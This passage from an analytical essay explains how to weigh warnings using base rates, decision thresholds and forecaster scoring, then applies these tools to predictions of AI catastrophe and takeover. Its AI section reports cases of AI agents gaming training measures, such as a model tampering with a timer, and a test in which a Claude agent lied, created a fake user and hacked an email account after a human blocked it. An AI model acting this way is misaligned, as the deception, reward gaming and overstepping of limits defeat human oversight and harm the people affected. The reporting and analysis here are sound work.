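The share of past warnings that came true can't serve as the base rate here. If 30 percent of similar warnings proved right, that figure already takes the warning into account. Multiplying its odds by 10 would count the warning twice and raise the probability to 81 percent. A minister who starts from such a share should adjust it only for what sets this warning apart from the others, such as Mazur's hallmark of normal research at a recognised institution.

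### Frequent warners, shared sources and filtered news

Now suppose the engineer would warn 90 percent of the time if the danger was real and 60 percent of the time if it was not. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the warning raises the probability from 2 to 3 percent. Silence from this engineer would be more informative, cutting the odds of danger to a quarter of their previous value, because the engineer stays quiet 10 percent of the time when the danger is real and 40 percent of the time when it is not.

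Suppose instead that the original engineer's warning has a ratio of 10, and two other experts repeat it. If their warnings had the same ratio and rested on separate evidence, the three ratios would multiply to 1,000 and the probability would be 95 percent. If they had only read the engineer's report, the probability would stay at 17 percent. Most cases lie in between. If each expert did some checking of their own that justified a ratio of 2, the probability would be 45 percent. The minister should therefore ask the later experts what they know that the engineer did not.

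A minister may also hear only from people who are alarmed. Suppose 100 analysts examine the payments system independently, each as good as the engineer. Even if the system is sound, about four of them will warn, and there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will. News that an analyst has warned is therefore almost no evidence of danger. With ten analysts instead of 100, the same news would be about three times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not. The number of warnings is much more useful, since about 40 of the 100 would warn if the danger was real. An adviser who passes on an alarm should therefore also report how many people looked and found nothing to worry about.

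### The probability at which action pays

Acting on a warning is worthwhile when the probability of the harm, times the loss it would cause, times the share of that loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose the failure of a payments system would cost $100 billion, and rebuilding the system would cost $5 billion and prevent half the loss. If the failure were certain, rebuilding would prevent $50 billion in losses. The cost of rebuilding is a tenth of that, so rebuilding is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 10 percent.

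The engineer's warning has a 17 percent chance of being right, which is above the threshold. If the minister acted on 100 warnings like it, about 83 would come to nothing. Acting would cost 500 and prevent losses of 850 in the other 17 cases. The country would be 350 better off, even though a journalist could truthfully write that the minister was wrong five times out of six. A minister who acted only on warnings that were more likely right than wrong would give up that gain.

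Doctors use the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who put the treatment threshold at 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. In the minister's case B is 45 and H is 5, which again gives 10 percent. The threshold varies widely between diseases. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain before they give chemotherapy to someone with a suspicious spot on the lung (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

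Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a person minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. An official who minds harm caused by a precaution twice as much as harm caused by neglect would have a threshold of 20 percent instead of 10. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. If 17 percent is already the chance that the payments system fails, the fact that many weak systems never fail is no reason for the minister to lower it further.

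Relief agencies face the same choice before floods. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2014) describes a British trial of heavy-rain alerts in which flooding followed nine of 36 advisories. If a precaution prevented the whole loss, it would be worth taking after every advisory as long as the loss was more than four times the precaution's cost. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add an extra cost for acting in vain, such as damage to an agency's reputation or the work of returning supplies to the warehouse. If this adds 50% to the cost of each false alarm, the loss has to be at least 5.5 times the cost of the precaution.

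British emergency responders were much stricter. They said that if fewer than 70 percent of their actions proved worthwhile, they could do little more than raise awareness. By the rule above, that threshold makes sense only if a precaution costs 70 percent of what it would save, or if false alarms greatly harm the responders.

The person who warns and the people who must respond may also have different thresholds for acting. The blog post *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that if losing a flock is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. A commenter replies that the ratio may be 100 for the shepherd but only 10 for the neighbours who have to come running. The twentieth false alarm may still be worthwhile to the shepherd, but by then the neighbours will have stopped coming. The shepherd can avoid some of this problem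 by stating a probability that the neighbours can compare with their own thresholds.

### Precautions carry risks too

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, offers no guidance because it forbids both action and inaction. For example, a ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Long testing protects patients from unsafe drugs but also delays drugs that would save lives.

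Sunstein's most detailed case is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. That might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six. But expensive rules reduce incomes, and poorer people tend to die younger. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death ran from $7 million to $50 million, and one of the most careful was $15 million. On these figures the arsenic rule would cause between four and 29 deaths a year, so it might do more harm than good if it saved only six lives. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of the estimates of deaths from regulatory spending, and both the effect and its causes are in dispute. Higher water bills might also drive people to private wells containing more arsenic.

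He accepts the use of a threshold, and thinks it sensible to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster. But his examples imply that the cost of acting must include any new risks it creates. If rebuilding the payments system could itself cause failures with an expected loss of 3, the cost rises from 5 to 8 and the threshold from 10 to 16 percent. People tend to leave such risks out because they look only at the danger in front of them. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, many people took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably put some of them in more danger than the sniper did.

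False alarms can also do harm when they don't lead to regulation. Forecasters expected the 1998 El Niño to bring drought to southern Africa, and farmers planted less, but the drought did not come. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that many people had mistaken a forecast of higher risk for a definite prediction, and that there was a public backlash.

Costs add up across warnings, too. Acting on fifty warnings that each meet the 10 percent threshold would cost 250, but a ministry with a budget of 20 could afford to act on only four. It should rank them by the expected loss that each unit of spending would prevent, which may push the working threshold well above 10 percent. Officials' attention is also limited. The benefits may add up to less than they seem, because several warnings may concern the same loss, which can be prevented only once.

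The rule is least reliable for claims of enormous loss. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.001 percent, and nobody can tell a probability that small from one a hundred times smaller. A warner could justify almost any precaution by describing a bigger catastrophe. The plaintiffs who said that the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth relied on a loss of this kind. An official facing such a claim should focus on whether the harm could happen at all, and should ask whether the precaution might lead to an equally large loss by an equally speculative route.

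### Cheap, reversible and staged responses

Most decisions include options between doing nothing and rebuilding everything. The table shows three hypothetical responses to the payments warning, again assuming a possible loss of 100.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Worth choosing above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a small team to watch for signs of failure | 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
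| Also buy backup equipment and rehearse using it | 1 | 20% | 6% |
| Rebuild the system | 5 | 50% | 13% |

The last column compares each response with the cheaper one above it. Rebuilding costs 4 more than the backup equipment and prevents 30 more of the loss, so it becomes the best choice only above a probability of 13 percent. Cheaper options therefore lower the probability at which a government should act, and raise the probability at which it should choose the most expensive response.

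A quick inquiry can also be worth its cost. Suppose 100 warnings each have a 6 percent chance of being right. Rebuilding after all of them would cost 500 and save only 300. Suppose also that an inquiry costs 0.5 and confirms 80 percent of correct warnings but also 10 percent of false ones. The 100 inquiries cost 50 and confirm about 14 warnings, of which about five are correct. Rebuilding after those 14 costs about 70 and saves 240, for a net gain of about 120 after the cost of the inquiries.

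Inquiries take time, however, so waiting for one suits slow dangers better than fast ones. If the delay meant that rebuilding prevented only a quarter of the loss, the whole gain from waiting would disappear. David Sencer rejected storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 for a similar reason.

Agreeing on the steps in advance saves some of that time. The British rain alerts had three levels, for probabilities of 10, 20 and 40 percent. In the trial, 86 percent of responders called the alerts useful, but only 59 percent took any action after an advisory. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues propose matching each alert level to its own actions, with money set aside and a named person responsible. The German Red Cross provided €100,000 for a trial fund in Uganda and €50,000 for one in Togo, to pay for action when a flood forecast reached a set level.

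Early steps can be cheap and largely reversible. In 2008 the Red Cross bought relief supplies for West Africa after a forecast of heavy seasonal rain. When floods came, supplies were available in about two days instead of 40, and if there had been no floods, the agency could have kept most of them for later. In Somalia, warnings began 11 months before the famine of 2011, but for several months donors funded only 47 percent of the aid appeal. Within two months of the declaration of famine, they had given more than the original request, but by then conditions were so bad that the agencies nearly doubled it.

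A staged response also needs a date when it expires unless someone renews it. A fixed review date might have shortened the FDA's long delay in reapproving food irradiation.

### Scoring someone who warns of a 5 percent danger

If 14 independent warnings each describe a 5 percent chance of disaster, there is still a 49 percent chance that no disaster follows any of them. That chance falls below 5 percent only after 59 such warnings.

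A listener can do better than waiting for 59 by comparing the stated rate with an alternative rate. Suppose the listener initially thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 5 percent or 0.5 percent.

| Warnings without a disaster | Chance of this if the true rate is 5% | Chance of this if it is 0.5% | Odds in favour of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 49% | 93% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 20 | 36% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 |
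| 59 | 5% | 74% | 15 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% | 102 to 1 |

Twenty warnings with no disaster are therefore mild evidence that the warner exaggerates. The listener's own estimate for the next warning should fall from 2.75 to about 1.8 percent. In the payments example, that is just low enough that even the watching team is not worth its cost. But if one of the 20 warnings had been followed by a disaster, the odds would be about 4 to 1 in favour of the 5 percent rate.

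These figures assume 20 separate dangers. Someone who says every year that the same housing market has a 5 percent chance of crashing is giving something closer to one long warning, and ten years without a crash in that market are weaker evidence than the absence of a crash in ten different markets. The warner also needs to say whether the 5 percent covers one year or the whole future.

When warners give probabilities, anyone can score them with a proper scoring rule. Lerch and colleagues explain that under such a rule forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance is 5 percent, a warner who says 5 percent will average 0.0475, one who says 20 percent will average 0.07, and one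 who says 0 percent will average 0.05, only slightly worse than the accurate warner. The logarithmic score suits rare disasters better because it heavily penalises anyone who gave almost no chance to something that then happened.

Scoring must also include cases where no disaster followed, because checking forecasters only after a disaster rewards exaggeration. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of checking a shop's sales forecast because strawberries sold out by midday. On days picked this way, even an honest forecast will look too low. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast, not by outcome, and then looking at what happened.

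The same applies to people who fail to warn. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Higher courts later cleared the scientists. A fair judgement of their advice would have to include the other times seismologists saw similar signs and no large earthquake followed.

### Which past cases to count

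Different reference classes give different base rates, and critics say that this makes the method arbitrary. The blog post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* gives the example of climate scientists, who are very likely to be right if classed with mainstream science, much less likely to be right if classed with highly politicised science, and almost certainly wrong if classed with scientific prophets of doom. The blogger suspects that with enough thought anyone could find a class to support any conclusion.

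The objection is good, but the third class in the example is poorly chosen. The blogger draws it from remembered failures, such as the famines Ehrlich predicted, and asserts that no scientific prediction of doom has come true. Including warnings about CFCs or the 2008 financial crisis would change that track record, as would excluding warnings whose outcome is still unknown.

One commenter on the post calls disputes over which reference class to use "reference class tennis" and prefers to examine how the danger would work. The blogger replies that people are so bad at this that even a crude comparison with past cases is usually more reliable. Another commenter would use only the cases that belong to all the proposed classes. A third points out that most disasters vary in scale, so a lack of small ones is some evidence against a large one. Small cases can also supply a base rate when no large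 one has ever happened.

An official can make the choice less arbitrary by picking two or three classes before looking up their base rates, and by reporting the whole range as well as the average. In Beck's inflation example, the base rate was about 20 percent over 73 years and zero over 30 years. He says a base rate of zero is rarely sensible. A common correction adds one year with the event and one without it to each count, which gives 21 percent for the longer period and 3 percent for the shorter one, with an average of 12 percent.

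Suppose a warning of high inflation then arrives with a likelihood ratio of 5. The probability becomes 58 percent with one class, 14 percent with the other and 41 percent with the average. If the threshold for acting is 10 percent, the official should act whichever class is used. If it is 30 percent, the decision depends on the class, and the official should admit this and look for more evidence or a response that does less harm if the warning is wrong.

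Beck would move far from the base rate only if underlying conditions had changed dramatically. He admits he stuck too closely to it and failed to foresee the inflation after the pandemic. But almost everyone who warns of a catastrophe believes that conditions have changed, so that claim needs its own evidence.

If nobody can agree on even a rough range of probabilities, some people recommend the maximin rule, choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. This rule ignores probability, so an official who follows it may base the decision on the most frightening story, whether that story is about the danger or the precaution.

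### What to write down before the outcome is known

One page is enough for most warnings. It should record:

1. The harm, the deadline, and what would count as the warning having come true.
2. The reference classes, chosen before looking up the numbers, and the base rate in each.
3. A range for the warner's likelihood ratio, and how often this person has warned about things that proved harmless.
4. How many people examined the danger, how many of them warned, and what evidence they share.
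5. The lowest and highest probability that result.
6. The loss, the share of it that action would prevent, the cost of acting (including any new risks), and the threshold.
7. The response chosen now, the evidence that would trigger the next step, and the date on which the response lapses.
8. One reason why the harm might still come and one reason why it might not.

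## What the record says about warnings of AI catastrophe

Many people discount warnings about AI because earlier warnings of technological doom came to nothing. The list of 22 prominent warnings gives this view some support, since the two about the end of life on Earth, Bill Joy's about nanomachines and the lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, were both false alarms. The fear behind the AI warnings is also old. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says futurists have been repeating since the 1960s that machines will design better machines until nobody can control them. Employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had just said that AI could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replied that nobody knows how to build such self-improving machines, and that enlarging today's language models won't be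 nearly enough.

### Probabilities without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on old failures. A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting how often similar things have happened, as car insurers do, or by reasoning from a reliable theory. Astronomers, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often a huge one should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither method works for human extinction by AI, because there is no good set of similar events to count and no settled theory.

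That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero.

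Narayanan and Kapoor argue that choosing whom to believe by track record does not work for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never states a chance below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would have the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

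These figures assume that the two forecasters predict different events. If both predicted the same events, and a judge scored only those with a true chance below 1 percent, somewhat more than a thousand events would be enough under the logarithmic score. A judge could catch someone who exaggerates small risks in fields with many rare events, such as insurance. Nobody has a thousand possible AI catastrophes to score, so the conclusion still holds for the case Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

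Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates run high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader commented that someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk shouldn't be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it is no reason to think the risk is small, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess.

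Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view is that AI may change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but that people are wrong to treat it as a separate species. They set this out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restated it that September and added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They wrote both pieces before AI progress sped up in 2026 and planned to publish a book on the subject in 2027.

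### Alexander's reply

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander responded to someone who had cited an old panic about coffee as a reason not to worry about AI. He pointed out that people have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and al-Qaeda. A single failed alarm shows only that some alarms fail, and it is almost no evidence if an advocate went looking for it. Using old panics as a rule of thumb would require showing that needless alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubted that anyone had done this or could.

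He found the same fault in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The episode shows that a confident expert can be wrong, but it doesn't show that today's confident experts are wrong.

The counts of past warnings partly provide what Alexander asked for. Mazur judged 42 percent of the health warnings he studied to be false, and roughly a third of the prominent warnings proved right. Neither set is a fair sample, but they don't support the view that a serious warning is almost certainly wrong.

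The record of extinction warnings is also hard to interpret because nobody alive can have seen one come true. Suppose that people have issued 20 of them. If all were groundless, we would now see 20 failures. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of being right, extinction would have followed in 64 percent of possible histories, and the survivors in the rest would also see 20 failures. A perfect record of failure is therefore weak evidence that the warnings were groundless. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made the same point in a 2005 *Nature* article on whether particle colliders could destroy the planet. They relied on Earth having formed later than most rocky planets, which would be unlikely if such disasters were frequent, and did not count Earth's survival as evidence of safety.

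This is not evidence that the AI warnings are right. It also doesn't apply to smaller disasters, which leave survivors. An AI accident that killed 100,000 people would be on record, and the fact that none has happened so far is mild evidence against the most serious warnings.

### Three warnings that events have tested

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. It also said it was not sure that withholding the model was the right decision. It released the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, and the delay was not what prevented the harm, since the harm did not follow the release either. People did use much stronger models for spam and fake news sites a few years later, so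 OpenAI was right about the kind of tool but expected the harms too soon, and none of them was systemic.

In January 2024, respondents to a World Economic Forum survey ranked misinformation and disinformation first among risks for the next two years, and the Forum linked this to AI and to that year's elections. Before the New Hampshire primary, an automated call imitating President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote. But Meta said in December that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections, and Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed 78 election deepfakes and found that about half were not meant to deceive. The warning about AI fakes was a false alarm for 2024. Someone judging the warning about disinformation in general might disagree, because Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote that December over a covert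 online campaign, though the campaign relied mainly on paid promotion and coordinated accounts.

The best-supported warning is that AI systems will learn to cheat on the measures people use to train them. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. In 2025 METR, a group that tests AI models, reported that an OpenAI model had tampered with the timer when told to make a program run faster.

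*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a worse case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of a Claude agent. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human blocked it, the agent lied, created a fake user to vouch for the code and hacked the maintainer's email. The warning has proved right about the behaviour, but it is still undecided whether it is right about large-scale harm.

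### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

The 2022 tournament also asked short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores the 38 out of 172 that had been settled, and finds that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
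|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had also given the higher estimates of extinction risk, but the tournament's results on green technology are a reason to be cautious about trusting them more. Both groups overestimated progress in that field, and the experts did so by more. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which proved right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

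The two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, and individual participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. A minister therefore can't use this record to choose between the 3 percent and the 0.38 percent, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The next group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

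People who warn about AI have also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, which they later revised to 75 percent. The scenario predicted that models would score 85 percent on a software repair test by mid-2025, but the best scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025), who had thought very fast progress plausible for that year, judged that actual progress was only slightly faster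 than the historical rate.

Few people who issue such warnings grade themselves in public like this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. He also had an earlier success with a 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026. Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that the forecast reads like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the period, though he co-wrote the scenario and so is not an independent judge.

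### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned of AI catastrophe for longer and with more confidence than almost anyone. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people who adopted Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom without checking it were overlooking a mixed record.

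Garfinkel thought two of Yudkowsky's predictions were fairly clear failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought its deliberate misuse virtually certain. A couple of years later he expected his own small institute to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel called other examples debatable. In 2008, for instance, Yudkowsky argued that one small project might suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world without much computing power. Since then, progress has come mainly from several large companies using enormous amounts of computing power.

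Critics replied that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote the earliest of these forecasts and had long ago told readers to disregard anything he wrote before 2002. They also objected that a list of failures is an incomplete track record because it omits, for example, that he took the danger seriously years before most AI researchers did. He had also given AI at least a 16 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, while Paul Christiano, whose warnings are more moderate, gave 8 percent.

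Both replies have some force. The early forecasts are weak evidence of his judgement in middle age, but they show that he has been very confident about a technological catastrophe before and was wrong, so his confidence should carry less weight. His arguments should be judged separately, and other people make many of the same arguments while giving much lower probabilities of catastrophe.

### What the warners of November 2026 said

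Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, with people as powerless to stop them as one person would be against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and said the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments slowed development.

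A week later he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. The figures are consistent, since a steady 10 percent a year would compound to 27 percent over three years, and he expects much of the risk to come later and to be higher at full speed.

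Some reports dropped the qualifications from the warnings they covered. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, a top researcher says AI will probably kill most of us. The researcher, Christiano, made a weaker claim, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada but accounts for about a quarter of deaths, so an AI accident could be the most likely cause with a probability well under 50 percent.

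On 10 November the AI Futures Project published a forecast with a shorter deadline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

| Forecast | Deadline | Hit | False alarm |
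|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: AI takeover, about even odds at full speed | November 2029 | AI systems are in control and nobody can stop them | Development ran at full speed and no takeover came |
| Christiano: superintelligence, perhaps one in three | November 2027 | AI is much better than humans at almost everything | No such system, though nobody slowed down |
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher, probable | End of 2027 | A leading company would rather keep only its AI researchers than the world's best human ones working without AI | No company is in that position, though nobody slowed down |
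| AI Futures Project: AI beats top experts, 35 to 65 percent | End of 2027 | It does so at virtually all tasks | It does not, though nobody slowed down |

All four depend on what developers do. If developers slow down substantially, the forecasts about capability become undecided, like Johnston's warning about a supersonic fleet that nobody built. The takeover warning could count as averted if, say, an AI system tried to escape control and nearly succeeded. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. If they do, nobody may ever be able to score his warning.

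Even at full speed, three quiet years would be weak evidence against him. A listener who began with equal confidence in a 50 percent risk and a 1 percent risk would end at 2 to 1 in favour of 1 percent. The forecasts of capability are a better test, because they fall due by the end of 2027 and people will be able to check them. No company is likely to fire all its researchers to show that AI can do their work, so someone should decide beforehand what other evidence would settle whether the forecasts were right. A superhuman AI researcher would also not be a harm in itself. The AI Futures Project warns that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, but it gives no probability for the disaster that might follow.

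### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and the authors' median dates are somewhat later |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2029, and Eli Lifland's is the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
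| August 2026 | Little change, with Kokotajlo giving even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change to faster progress in coding than they had expected, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Three months later they moved their dates sharply.

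The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that the multiplier would be at least that high by November, so either the model was poor or the measurement is off. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would put AI's multiplier between 1.2 and 2.4.

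Most of the update's methods point to 2027. Projecting employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Some of the other methods use METR's estimate, so their results would shift together if METR revised it.

### Which marks of a true warning they have

Mazur found that true warnings came more often from normal research at recognised institutions. The warning about AI systems cheating on the measures used to train them fits this pattern most clearly, since researchers published it and others have since produced the behaviour in repeated tests. The AI Futures Project publishes its models and asks readers to find mistakes, so it also meets Richard Clarke's test of sharing the data. Christiano is a leading researcher, but his probabilities are his personal judgement. A recognised source does not guarantee that a warning is right, since OpenAI's alarm over GPT-2 also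 came from a respected laboratory.

Mazur's other mark was the absence of competing scares, and every warning of 2026 does badly on it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of alarm about AI safety in each year since 2023. The latest began in September 2026, after a security incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Coxon warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" but gave no probability. Many warnings at once may mean that people are copying one another or that they all see the same real danger. The official warnings about AI share prices add to the number but don't support the safety warnings, because they concern a different harm.

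Unlike the early Yudkowsky, Christiano has seldom given so grave a warning, which counts in his favour. In April 2023 he put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, with no near deadline, and he had underestimated how soon AI would win Olympiad gold. He now warns of a greater danger and expects it much sooner. He is also not obviously serving his own company's interests. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying on joining the board that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

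Company leaders are easier to suspect of self-interest. Hashim wrote in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* that Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described extreme danger but proposed timid policies, which let people dismiss him as another executive raising false alarms to shape regulation. Amodei has since gone further, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that governments get the power to block risky training. Such a rule might still favour large companies over small rivals, so the suspicion remains, but a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it.

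Like the four false alarms that Hansen and his colleagues identified, the takeover warnings extrapolate from a real observation. Some AI agents lie and cheat in tests, and the warnings extend this to systems far more capable than any that exist. Molina and Rowland made a similar extrapolation from laboratory chemistry to the ozone layer and were right. The AI warnings assume that much more capable systems will come soon and that the cheating will survive attempts to train it out. Progress so far supports the first assumption more than most forecasters expected. On the second, Christiano thinks that better grading will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.
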